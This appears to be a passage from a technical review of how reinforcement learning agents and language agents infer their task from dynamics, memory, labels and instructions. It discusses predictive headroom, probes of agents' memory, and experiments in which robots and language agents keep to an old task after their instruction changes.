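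However, the correlations do not prove that less conflict caused the higher success. An agent that has already learned its tasks makes smaller errors, which could make the gradients more uniform. The agents also had a lot left to learn, since those trained on the ten tasks in sequence made progress on only four. 3RL's advantage may therefore be better evidence about learning from limited practice than about how well a fully trained agent can do without a label.

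It is also unclear how much 3RL used dynamics, because its memory included rewards. Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the task in Meta-World may be "uncomplicated" and suggest testing tasks that are harder to tell apart.

Caccia and colleagues' second benchmark shows that memory can help even when dynamics provide no evidence about the task. The agent has to find the highest point of an unknown quadratic function, and each action is added to its position. This rule is the same in every task, so only the rewards can reveal the function. They ran more than 80,000 experiments with randomly chosen training settings, and 3RL was more robust than the other methods on problems with many dimensions. Among the best tenth of runs, however, they found no clear overall pattern, although 3RL led in one of the hardest settings. In this benchmark, memory seems mainly to have made success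 less dependent on good training settings.

### A label for training but not for acting

In their 2018 Atari experiments, Hessel and colleagues withheld the game's index from the policy but let the training algorithm use it. Their comparisons help distinguish the information the agent needs when it acts from the information its training algorithm needs.

All the agents were based on IMPALA, an earlier system whose network has an LSTM, so it can remember past observations. Hessel and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random player gets 0 per cent and a human gets 100 per cent. Plain IMPALA, which didn't use the index, had a median score of 59.7 per cent across the 57 games. A version that used the index to select a separate return estimate for each game did slightly worse. The full method, PopArt, also used the index to rescale each game's returns, and it reached 110.7 per cent.

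The index was therefore valuable mainly because it allowed this rescaling. The first two agents and PopArt trained on clipped rewards, which limits the size of each reward and reduces the differences between games. Without clipping, PopArt still reached 107.0 per cent, while plain IMPALA fell to 0.3 per cent because the games with large scores dominated its training. The fall had little to do with recognising the game, since IMPALA's policy had the same information about the current game as before.

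Hessel and colleagues trained a policy that beat the human score in at least half of the games without receiving the task index, though the images probably identify most of the games. They did not train a version that received the index, so their results don't show how much withholding it lowered the scores.

They also trained agents on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional levels seen in first person. PopArt raised the average score from 60.6 to 73.5 per cent, with each level's score capped at 100. The levels test skills such as navigation, memory and laser tag, but movement works the same way in all of them. An agent therefore has to recognise a level mostly from what it sees or what earns reward. The score on a test set was almost the same, at 72.8 per cent, but that set contained new versions of only two of the 30 levels.

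### Showing an agent the physics

Tasks that differ in their physics are a better test of whether an agent needs to know the dynamics. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) used CARL, a library that adds adjustable parameters to standard reinforcement learning problems. Of its 145 parameters, which include gravity, friction and mass, 99 per cent affect the dynamics and only 4 per cent affect the reward. An experimenter can hide the parameters or add them to the agent's observation. The experiments used standard agents that choose each action from the current observation.

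In one experiment, Benjamins and colleagues used CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They trained one general agent on 64 pole lengths without telling it the length, and a separate specialist for each length. The general agent completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes than the specialists. But it also had to learn all 64 tasks with one network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the length.

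Other experiments changed only whether the agent could see the parameter. In one by Benjamins and colleagues, a simulated robot had to walk while the viscosity of its surroundings varied from 1 to 2.5 times the usual value. Agents that saw the viscosity learned faster, reached a higher final score and failed less often in testing. Agents did best in testing when viscosity was the only parameter added to their observations. When they saw all the physical parameters, including those that never changed, their performance dropped more between training and testing.

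Seeing the context helped agents somewhat on most CARL problems, but not on a pendulum with a varying length. Over 20 training runs, agents scored about the same on average whether or not they saw the length. Those that saw it did better on some test lengths and far worse on others. In some runs the agents learned very little, which makes the averages uncertain.

*CARL* (2021), an earlier paper on the library, reports that seeing the length did help agents on the same pendulum, as did seeing the gravity or mass. Seeing the time step made little difference, and agents that saw the maximum speed learned more slowly at first but finished slightly ahead. The two papers used different learning algorithms and ranges of lengths, so how much a label helps evidently depends on more than the physics of the task.

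*CARL* also describes agents that learned to land a simulated spacecraft under a range of gravities centred on that of Mars. Agents that saw the strength of gravity earned more reward and crashed less often than those that did not on Mars and the Moon, which were both inside the training range. Both groups sometimes landed successfully under the stronger gravity of Earth and Neptune, though they crashed more often as gravity increased.

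In another CartPole experiment, Benjamins and colleagues varied gravity and pole length together, and the agent without the context did much better. They suspect the two effects cancelled out. Stronger gravity makes a pole fall faster and a longer pole falls more slowly, so some combinations behave alike. This can't be the whole explanation if gravity and pole length varied independently, because many combinations would still pair strong gravity with a short pole.

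A hidden context matters only if the best action depends on it. Even then, performance may drop only slightly if the agent rarely visits the states where the best actions differ, or if a compromise works almost as well. A memoryless agent that does well on a pendulum of unknown length has probably found a behaviour that suits many lengths, because the pendulum's current angle and speed don't reliably reveal its length.

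A visible context may make performance worse, even though an agent could ignore it, because the agent has to learn what the extra numbers mean. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that simply adding these numbers to the observation may be a poor way to provide them. 3RL also outperformed labelled agents, so a labelled agent's score is not a reliable upper limit for an unlabelled one. A small gap between the two may only mean that the labelled agent used its label badly.

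### Testing memory and labels together

A clearer experiment would compare four agents, with and without the label and with and without memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory raises the unlabelled agent's score from 0.37 to 0.42. This gain could come from task inference. If memory also raises the labelled agent's score, from 0.44 to 0.49, it probably helps in some other way, because that agent already knew its task. If the labelled agent stays at 0.44, task inference becomes the more likely explanation.

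Caccia and colleagues came close to this design when they combined a recurrent network with separate heads. However, separate heads change the network's structure as well as supplying the label, so that comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. The Newt experiments lack the two agents with memory.

Even comparing all four agents would not show what kind of evidence an agent with memory uses to identify the task. Withholding past rewards from its memory would rule out inference from rewards. Withholding past actions as well would test whether the agent had relied on how states change in response to its actions, although the states alone might still reveal a lot about the task.

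A large drop in performance without the label is also ambiguous, because the agent may have failed to use available evidence or there may have been none to use, as with the transitions in RoboDesk. Distinguishing these cases requires more than scores. It requires measuring a property of the tasks themselves, such as their predictive headroom, which is how much knowing the context would improve predictions of the next state over those based on the current state and action alone.

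## Measuring whether a benchmark requires inference

A benchmark can vary its physics from episode to episode and still give an agent little reason to work out which physics it faces. Researchers often use such benchmarks, including CARL, to compare prediction models with and without a context encoder. If adding the encoder brings no improvement, the encoder may work badly, or inferring the physics may not help on that benchmark. In October 2026, Smirnov and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish these cases.

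### Predictive headroom

Imagine two ideal predictors of the next state. Both know the current state, the action and the dynamics of every task, but only one knows the context. Each pays a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Predictive headroom is the average difference between their penalties:

I(c; s′ | s, a) = E[ ln P(s′ | s, a, c) − ln P̄(s′ | s, a) ]

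P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ d(c | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, c)

Here *c* is the context and d(c | s, a) is the share of visits to that state and action that come from context *c*. P̄ is therefore the best prediction possible without knowing the context or remembering earlier steps. The whole quantity is called conditional mutual information. It is zero when knowing the context doesn't improve the prediction, and it can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the context, which is ln 4 = 1.39 nats for four equally likely contexts.

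On the slippery floor, the agent slips with probability 0.1 in task A and 0.4 in task B. If the two tasks are equally likely, the best prediction is a slip probability of 0.25, which has an average penalty of 0.562 nats. Knowing the task lowers the penalty to 0.499 nats, so the headroom is 0.063 nats. On dry squares, the headroom is zero.

If agents in task B tend to slide into one corner, and nine out of ten visits to that corner come from B, the best prediction there becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the headroom falls to 0.021 nats. The floor is as slippery as before, but most of what the label would add can now be inferred from the agent's position.

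### Three comparisons in three environments

Smirnov and colleagues separate these effects by calculating three numbers. The fixed value is an average over states and actions chosen in advance, with each context weighted by how common it is overall. The matched value keeps those weights but uses the states and actions the agent visited. The visited value, which is the headroom itself, uses the same visited states and actions but weights each context by how often it was active there.

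They applied this to three simulated environments, using 5,000 episodes per setting from an agent that acted at random. Two are versions of a small empty grid. In Wind, a hidden wind can push the agent one cell along each axis after every move. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9. In the third, Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a point mass on a plane, and the agent sees the mass's position and velocity.

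The simulators' exact transition rules were known, so only the weights d(c | s, a) had to come from data. In the grids, the researchers recorded which contexts were active at each state and action, leaving out the episode they were scoring. In Attractor, where exact states rarely recur, they counted contexts among the most similar recorded states.

| Environment | Fixed | Matched | Visited (headroom) |
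|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

All three environments end up with low headroom, but for different reasons.

In Resistance, the contexts barely change the transitions. Four of the grid's seven actions, such as picking up an object, do nothing in an empty room, so a failure looks the same as a success. When an action has a visible effect, one success or failure provides only about 0.15 nats of information about the failure rate. Averaging over all actions lowers this to the fixed value of 0.062. Almost all of that remains in the visited value, so the agent's position gives little information about the context.

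Contexts in Wind differ greatly, but most of that difference does not appear in the headroom. Moving from the fixed to the matched value removes 29 per cent, since the agent spends time in places where the winds have more similar effects, such as along a wall that blocks them. The weights remove 88 per cent of the remainder because the agent drifts downwind, as described earlier, so its position is evidence about the wind.

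Part of that 88 per cent may instead come from differences in episode length. Episodes in the grid end when the agent reaches the goal, so a wind that blows towards the goal tends to produce shorter episodes and fewer transitions. The other winds then make up more of the data, and this imbalance can lower the headroom even if position reveals nothing. Attractor avoids the problem because every episode lasts 50 steps.

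Attractor is therefore the cleaner demonstration. The difference between the pulls of any two corners does not depend on the mass's position, so away from the boundaries every state is equally informative, and the first two values are equal. The fall from 1.006 to 0.109 comes from the information in the mass's position and velocity.

A rough calculation shows how the velocity reveals the corner over time. In one step, the pull changes the velocity along each axis by about 0.02, while random actions and noise typically change it by about 0.04. The pull always acts in the same direction, so over ten steps it adds about 0.22, while the random changes partly cancel and typically add up to only about 0.12.

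### Evidence that builds up in the current state

If the state accumulates evidence, wiping it should restore the headroom. Smirnov and colleagues tested this by resetting parts of the state during an episode without changing the hidden context.

| Reset | Wind | Attractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Everything, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
| Everything, every 2 steps | 0.723 | not reported |
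| Position only, every 10 steps | not reported | 0.143 |

In Attractor, a full reset moves the mass to a random position and sets its velocity to zero. Right after the reset, the state contains no evidence about the corner, and the estimated headroom returns to about 1.0 nats, close to the fixed value. The headroom then shrinks again as the mass picks up speed. Resetting only the position raises the average headroom very little, so most of the evidence must have been in the velocity.

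The Wind result is harder to interpret because a reset also moves the agent away from the walls, into places where the winds differ more. With resets every two steps, the headroom exceeds the matched value of 0.620 from the original data, which suggests that the change of location contributed. Location should matter much less in Attractor, where most states are equally informative.

Surroundings can stand in for memory more generally. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that someone once saw the page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less useful for predicting the next observation.

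Martin and colleagues tested agents that saw only their immediate surroundings on a grid and had to find a goal. A simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was drawn on the floor than one with 64 weights and no path. In another test, an agent with 256 weights that left its own fading trail did at least as well as a larger one without a trail. However, the researchers measure memory by the number of weights, which is different from remembering earlier steps. Their theorem also requires certainty about the past, while a position in the wind gives only probable evidence.

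If a memoryless agent does just as well as a recurrent agent in an environment, the recurrent agent's success there is no evidence that it used its memory to infer the task.

### What headroom leaves out

Smirnov and colleagues used three synthetic environments and did not train policies or compare returns. They measured what was available to a predictor under random behaviour, so measuring headroom under a trained policy requires data from that policy.

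The headroom can be low even on a benchmark that requires inference, if the agent that collected the data had already inferred the context. Suppose a trained agent works out that a box is heavy and pushes harder. Its action now reveals the weight, so a predictor given the action gains little from being given the weight as well. To find out whether a benchmark requires inference, it is safer to collect the data with a policy that has no memory and doesn't receive the context.

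Headroom also covers only one step. A context may hardly affect the next state but matter a great deal a second later, as with the small difference in friction described earlier. A context encoder could therefore help a planner that looks many steps ahead even when one-step headroom is low. The encoder might also make training easier.

The main limitation of headroom is that it ignores reward. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes a case where two contexts reward opposite actions. If the two contexts have the same transitions, headroom is zero even though the agent needs to know which context it is in. Headroom can also be high when the same behaviour is best in every context.

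Several groups have therefore looked at returns. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call an environment memory-improvable if agents that see more of the state outperform otherwise similar agents that see less. This gap estimates what a good memory could recover, but it can mislead. In most of the robot control tasks they examined, which hid either positions or velocities, recurrent agents without the hidden information beat memoryless agents that could see everything. The recurrent network must have helped in some way besides recovering the missing information. Changing the width of the network or the number of simulations run in parallel also altered the scores considerably.

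*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by building each game in two versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it. It measures how much return an agent with memory loses when part of the state is hidden, and how much adding memory changes the return when nothing is hidden. Two of the memory networks tested earned almost the same average return on the partly hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471. The first lost 0.090 less than the second when part of the state was hidden, but its return was 0.091 lower when nothing was hidden. Comparing only their returns on the partly hidden games would have made the two look equally good at recovering hidden information.

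An agent may also use its history without benefiting from it. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) audited 37 scenarios in which several agents cooperate. In all 37, an agent's history helped predict its next action even when its current observation was taken into account, but memory significantly improved returns in only 16. One of the other 21 was Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and have good reason to remember hints. The standard training methods may have failed to learn how to use memory effectively there, so the lack of a benefit doesn't prove that memory can't help on that benchmark.

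### Computer tasks that require probing

Another approach is to design tasks around the evidence they require. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse. They sort tasks into three levels:

- **I₀:** General knowledge and what is already on the screen are enough. The agent may need many actions, but it has no hidden property to discover.
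- **I₁:** The agent has to try something, and the result directly shows the missing fact. Hovering over an icon to reveal its label is an example.
- **I₂:** The agent has to compare the result with the action that caused it. If an object moves 60 pixels, the agent can work out the mouse's sensitivity only if it knows how far it moved the mouse.

A task gets the lowest level that allows reliable success within a fixed number of interactions. I₂ is the closest to inferring a task from dynamics in the strict sense, because the evidence is a whole transition. A designer can assign a level before running any agent, since this requires only reasoning about how the task works, whereas measuring headroom requires data.

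LatentGUIWorld has three pairs of short tasks, with 150 test episodes per task. In Drag, the agent puts a shape into its matching outline. In Ten-Choice, it finds the one icon out of ten that hides a given message. Drag and Ten-Choice each have a version with an ordinary cursor and a version where the cursor stays in the centre and the view moves, as in a first-person game, with a sensitivity that varies between episodes. In Rotation, the agent turns part of a picture until it lines up with the rest, and both versions hide how strongly and in which direction the picture responds.

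The table gives success rates in per cent. LatentLearner-9B is a much smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained on 24,000 scripted demonstrations of probing and correction. The last column shows the results after further reinforcement learning, with a separate model for each pair of tasks.

| Task | Level | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | LatentLearner-9B | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
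| Drag, moving cursor | I₀ | 100 | 100 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Drag, moving view | I₂ | 2.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 92.0 |
| Ten-Choice, moving cursor | I₁ | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Ten-Choice, moving view | I₂ | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 75.3 |
| Rotation, inner control | I₂ | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 27.3 |
| Rotation, outer control | I₂ | 56.7 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The general-purpose models did perfectly on the I₀ and I₁ tasks and much worse on the I₂ versions. Each model used a different interface, so comparisons between the versions of a task are more reliable than comparisons between models.

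Even so, the need to infer a sensitivity can't explain the whole gap. Using a mouse to move the view is also unfamiliar, and the levels are designed for agents that already know which control schemes are possible. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the environment was egocentric, meaning that the view moves, and instructed it to explore first, its successes rose from 28 to 41 out of 50 on Ten-Choice and from 1 to 11 out of 50 on Drag. Some of its failures therefore came from not realising what kind of problem it faced. It received both hints together, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

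Success on an I₂ task isn't proof of inference either. In the moving-view version of Drag, the shape travels between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far as the agent intends, depending on the sensitivity. An agent that ignores the sensitivity and keeps aiming at the target would at least halve the remaining distance with every move, so with enough moves it could reach the target without inferring the sensitivity.

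Lu and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent adjusted the size of its movements. An agent that has identified a sensitivity *g* should move the mouse by the remaining distance divided by *g*. The correlation between the agent's relative movement size and 1/*g* was 0.610 after the demonstrations and 0.803 after reinforcement learning. The first figure covers only the 80 episodes in which the agent moved the shape at all, but the relationship also strengthened on the 79 episodes shared by both versions of the agent. This is good evidence that the agent adapts to the sensitivity, though only under familiar dynamics, because the test sensitivities came from the same ranges as the training ones.

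The interface also limits what an agent can infer, because the agent can only test what its actions and observations allow. Retraining the model to use single click and drag commands, which give no feedback until they finish, cut its average success from 50.0 to 19.6 per cent. It still solved the ordinary version of Drag every time, but its success on ordinary Ten-Choice dropped from 99.3 to 2.0 per cent because it could no longer see a label before committing to a click.

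### Checking a benchmark

These results suggest a short procedure for anyone who wants to use a benchmark as a test of task inference.

1. **Look for static cues.** Train a classifier to name the task from a single observation. If it succeeds, the benchmark can't show that an agent inferred its task from transitions.
2. **Calculate the fixed, matched and visited values.** Use the simulator's transition rules and data from a memoryless policy that doesn't receive the context. A low fixed value calls for contexts that differ more. If only the matched value is low, the agent needs to visit more informative states. Widening the range of a parameter doesn't reliably solve either problem.
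3. **Investigate any large fall from matched to visited.** Check first whether some contexts supply more of the data, for instance because their episodes last longer. If they don't, the state is probably accumulating evidence. Resetting it may help, but the reset has to include velocities as well as positions.
4. **Estimate the error.** Estimates of information can come out above zero when there is none. Tessera and colleagues shuffle each agent's actions within an episode and repeat their calculation. For headroom, the equivalent is to shuffle the context labels between episodes.
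5. **Check that the context affects the return.** Run the comparison of four agents described earlier, giving each the same training budget, and repeat it with past rewards withheld from memory. Tasks that call for opposite actions give the clearest test. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Zero-Shot Actuator Inversion* introduces a benchmark built around reversed controls, and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Zero-Shot Actuator Inversion* (2026) reports that a method with context inference scored more than twice as high there as training on varied dynamics alone.

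## Probes and changed instructions in trained agents

Predictive headroom describes a benchmark, so it doesn't show what a particular agent has learned about its task. To find that out, researchers can examine the agent's internal activity, or change its memory or instructions and observe what it does next.

### What a probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's internal activity. Suppose an agent on the slippery floor has a hidden state h of 256 numbers. The researchers freeze the agent's weights, run it in both tasks, and record h together with the true task. They then choose 256 weights w and a constant b so that

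P(task B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

fits the recorded tasks as closely as possible, and they test the probe on new episodes. If it does well, a weighted sum of the hidden numbers is enough to identify the task.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could do the inference itself. Even a linear probe sometimes can. For example, if a hidden state stored every past outcome in its own slot and never combined them, a linear probe could compute the exact belief by weighting each slip and each safe step by its evidence for B, even though the agent had never computed that belief.

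High probe accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses the information either, because the policy may ignore the part of the hidden state that the probe relies on. To test whether the agent uses it, researchers have to alter that part and see whether the agent's actions change. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, in networks that simulate an environment, between information that can be decoded and a state that changes later predictions when altered.

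### Physical properties in a robot hand's memory

The best-known early probes of this kind come from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which OpenAI's robotics team trained a policy with an LSTM memory in simulations whose physical properties varied widely. The policy never received the values of those properties. The team then trained probes to predict from the LSTM's state whether a property was above or below its average, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probes had a hidden layer of 64 units, so they were not linear.

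At the start of an episode, the probes were little more accurate than chance. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80 per cent for the cube's size but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for its mass. The team suggests that size matters more for turning a face. A second policy, which flipped a plain block by tossing it, stored more information about mass, which matters for tossing.

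The result for size is weaker evidence of inference from dynamics than it looks. The policy receives the cube's position, and the largest cube's centre sits about 8 millimetres higher above the palm than the smallest cube's, so a single observation of a cube at rest might reveal its size. The probe recovered very little about mass, which shows mainly in how the cube responds to force.

With eight possible sizes, a probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off near 2 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely sizes. The team takes this to mean that the policy stores only what it needs, but the probe may have missed some of what the policy stored. Accuracy in predicting the block's size rose from 68 per cent for the policy with the least varied training to 83 per cent for the one with the most varied. The more varied policies had also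 trained for longer, so variety may not explain the whole increase.

In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and eventually about 4 seconds per flip. When the team wiped the LSTM's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. But the wipe also erased any information the memory held about the movement in progress, so the slowdown alone doesn't show that the policy had been using an estimate of the physics.

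In another test, the team left the memory alone and resampled the physical properties. Flips slowed down again, and the hand was more likely to fail than after a memory wipe. An out-of-date memory was apparently worse than an empty one, as we'd expect if the policy was acting on stored information about the old physics. This test gives much better evidence than the probes do that the policy uses its memory.

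When the team disabled a random joint partway through, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but performance never quite matched trials in which the joint was disabled from the start. The team wonders whether the memory had "locked in" some information. Correct inference can produce the same delay if the agent assumes that its task never changes. On the slippery floor, an agent that has reached odds of 99 to 1 for task A would need about 15 steps to return to even odds if the task changed to B, and another 15 to reach 99 to 1 for B.

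### Comparing memory with an exact belief

In small problems, researchers can calculate the correct belief and compare an agent's memory with it. Alver and Precup (2021) made this comparison indirectly in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* by replacing the memory. They trained an ordinary RL² agent and a second agent whose memory they wiped after every episode. From the second episode on, they told the second agent which task it was in.

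In one environment, one of two slot machines always paid 1 and the other paid nothing. Both agents earned an average of 9.5 from ten pulls, the highest possible expected total when the first pull is a guess. In the second environment, a goal lay at the left or right end of a corridor, and both agents took an average of 15.5 steps to reach it. Alver and Precup conclude that RL² carries a belief about the task from one episode to the next.

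The match shows that an agent in these environments only needs to carry over the task's identity, but not that RL² stores that identity as a belief. With two machines, "the left one gives the reward" and "pull the left one" lead to the same behaviour, so RL² could do just as well by remembering its last successful action. The agents also learned the task from rewards and from where an episode ended, because the corridor's physics never varied.

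Their account does explain why, as other researchers had reported, an RL² agent trained to run forwards could not run backwards. If the agent's memory only distinguishes the tasks it trained on, it cannot represent a new one.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined the memory of trained LSTM networks. They trained the networks on ten prediction problems and four slot-machine problems, each 20 steps long, and found that the networks behaved almost identically to exact Bayesian solutions.

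To compare the internal states, they fed both systems the same history and trained a network to translate one system's state into the other's. They then checked how accurate the translated state was and whether it led to the same outputs as the original. If the translation passes both checks in both directions, the two systems perform equivalent computations.

The translation worked well only from the LSTM's state to the Bayesian one. Translating back often gave different outputs, which the researchers attribute to the LSTM storing more information than it needs. For example, the Bayesian state is two heads and one tail after both heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may be in a different state after each sequence, and the count alone isn't enough to recover which. Training does not penalise the LSTM for keeping this extra information.

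Mikulik and colleagues also found that in the slot-machine problems, untrained networks often matched the Bayesian state about as closely as trained ones did. A large random network tends to give every history a distinct state, so a translator can compute the correct belief from that state, much as the linear probe did from the list of slips. A study that reports only decoding accuracy therefore needs an untrained network for comparison. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reports that recurrent agents' hidden states contain information about the exact belief in a wider set of problems. The same caution applies there, as it does to any measure of how much information is present.

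The most direct successor is *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025), which applied the two-way test to six kinds of problem, some with hidden states that change over time. It compared RL² with an agent whose encoder learns by predicting observations and rewards, as in VariBAD. Even where both agents acted optimally, the predictive agent's state was closer to the exact belief. An agent can evidently act optimally without a compact belief anywhere in its memory.

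In one problem, RL² also acted worse than the predictive agent. Of ten slot machines, nine paid 1 and one paid 5. An eleventh paid at most 1, but its payout showed which machine paid 5. For instance, a payout of 0.3 meant machine 3. Choosing at random among the ten earns 1.4 on average, so playing the eleventh earns less at first. Only the predictive agent learned the optimal strategy. As in the T-shaped maze, where the clue was behind the starting point, the agent trained on reward alone had trouble discovering that it was worth getting the information first.

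### Changing the memory directly

More recent work has edited the memory of trained agents. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained recurrent agents in the RL² style on random 10-by-10 mazes, where the agent sees only the nine cells around it. After a few attempts at the same maze, an agent settles on a route, and its hidden state then goes through nearly the same cycle in every episode.

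Li and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the route. They took the hidden state of an agent that had already adapted to a maze, randomised everything except its values in those directions, and gave the result to an agent starting out in the same maze. Agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a route, but only about 50 with the transplanted hidden state. When the researchers instead randomised only those directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared.

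This causal evidence, which a probe can't provide, shows that the agent acts on this part of its memory. The memory could contain a description of the maze, but it could just as well contain a stored route.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) uses both methods on a model trained to predict sequences of observations and actions. Linear probes could estimate from the model's activity which subgoal it was pursuing. A learned control signal for "go to blue" made a simulated ant turn towards the blue area whenever the researchers switched the signal on. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the researchers replaced the belief inside a transformer with one from a different history. The transformer's predictions then fitted that other history almost as well as an unaltered transformer's predictions fit its own. This transformer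 predicts but doesn't act, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would use such a belief.

### When the robot's surroundings reveal the task

An agent that receives a task label may still rely on other cues. In two studies from 2026, agents that were given an instruction appeared to work out the task from the scene or the recent history instead. Neither study is about inferring a task from dynamics, and most of the agents either learned by imitation or are language models.

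In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They trained a linear probe on the policy's visual features alone, without the instruction, to tell apart ten tasks in which a simulated arm moves objects. The probe identified the correct task in 95.8 per cent of about 100 test examples.

The probe could hardly distinguish the tasks before the robot grasped anything, but it was nearly perfect afterwards. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran two instructions from the same starting scene. The images were almost identical at first and differed only after the robot began to carry out its instruction. Much of what the probe detected therefore resulted from the robot's own earlier actions, just as an agent's position in the hidden wind reflects where the wind has already pushed it.

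The probe doesn't show that the policy relies on these cues, so Chen and colleagues changed the instruction partway through a task. In simulation, three leading policies completed more than 90 per cent of single tasks, but after a switch they completed the new task only 25 to 40 per cent of the time. On a real robot in a mock kitchen, a fine-tuned policy completed 90 per cent of single tasks, but only 33 per cent of new tasks after a switch. It often got stuck or carried on with the old task, for example by putting a bowl on the shelf after the instruction had changed to the sink.

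Chen and colleagues trace this to how people collect demonstrations. Each recording follows one instruction from start to finish, and recordings of different tasks soon diverge. A robot already holding a tea bag is nearly always doing the tea-bag task, so a network can predict the demonstrated action without using the instruction. The data almost never contain the same situation paired with different instructions that call for different actions.

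They measure the effect of the instruction in a given state s with

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

where A is the action, L is the instruction and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two instructions are equally likely, and the robot always goes left under one and right under the other. Someone who doesn't know the instruction faces an uncertainty of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, someone who knows it faces none, and the measure is 0.69. If the policy ignores the instruction, the measure is zero. It has the same form as predictive headroom, with the instruction in place of the context and the action in place of the next state.

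Across several models and training methods, the average of this measure correlated at 0.74 with success after a switch. But Chen and colleagues point out that the value can be high without success, because an instruction may change the robot's actions from one wrong choice to another. A low value isn't always a fault, since a robot should reach for the same handle whether it will open or close the door.

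Their remedy is to generate the missing examples, which are short movements from a state in one task to a similar state in another, followed by the second task under its own instruction. On the real robot, success after a switch rose from 33 to 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent on single tasks. A breakdown of five switches in the same paper averages 40 per cent before and 84 per cent after, so the figures depend on which switches one counts, but the improvement is large either way. The improvement also supports their explanation, because the new data specifically break the link between state and task.

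*DISC* describes similar failures. Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, received an instruction about a white bowl and went to the microwave. Another policy, told to turn on the stove and put a frying pan on it, only placed the pan. *DISC* instead uses the instruction to generate all the weights of a small policy that sees only the scene. In the test where nine tasks share the same objects and containers, this method succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time, against 78.5 per cent for the best conventional policy. Guessing would succeed only about one time in nine, so the conventional policy must have been following instructions most of the time when the scene alone could not identify the task.

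### Language agents that keep to the old task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found a related problem in language models that act in text-based environments. They took 400 situations from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the models they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3 per cent of its responses on household tasks, 36.7 per cent on science tasks and 94.6 per cent on shopping tasks.

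Acting without a description can be sensible, because the models could still see their earlier actions. An agent that has just picked up a phone and walked to a safe can make a reasonable guess about its task. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of responses when the history suggested a next step, and in 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or destination. This looks like task inference from the agent's own history. But the guess may be wrong, and the models could have asked without penalty. In another experiment, the models received garbled descriptions and could get the original by asking about what was missing, but they asked nothing in 82 per cent of episodes.

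In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with a different, complete one and left everything else unchanged. They chose the new task so that the next action in the original recording would be wrong, for example selecting blue when the customer wants red. They measured how often models took that action anyway throughout fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations. The table gives percentages for three of the seven models.

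| Model | Environment | Before fine-tuning | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Household | 0.6 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shopping | 7.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 2.6 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shopping | 0.1 | 3.4 | 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Household | 6.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |
| Ministral-8B | Shopping | 4.9 | 1.9 | 22.9 |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the early increase may only reflect the models learning to write valid actions, since unreadable responses counted as not repeating the old action. That can hardly explain most of the rise between 20 and 800 updates.

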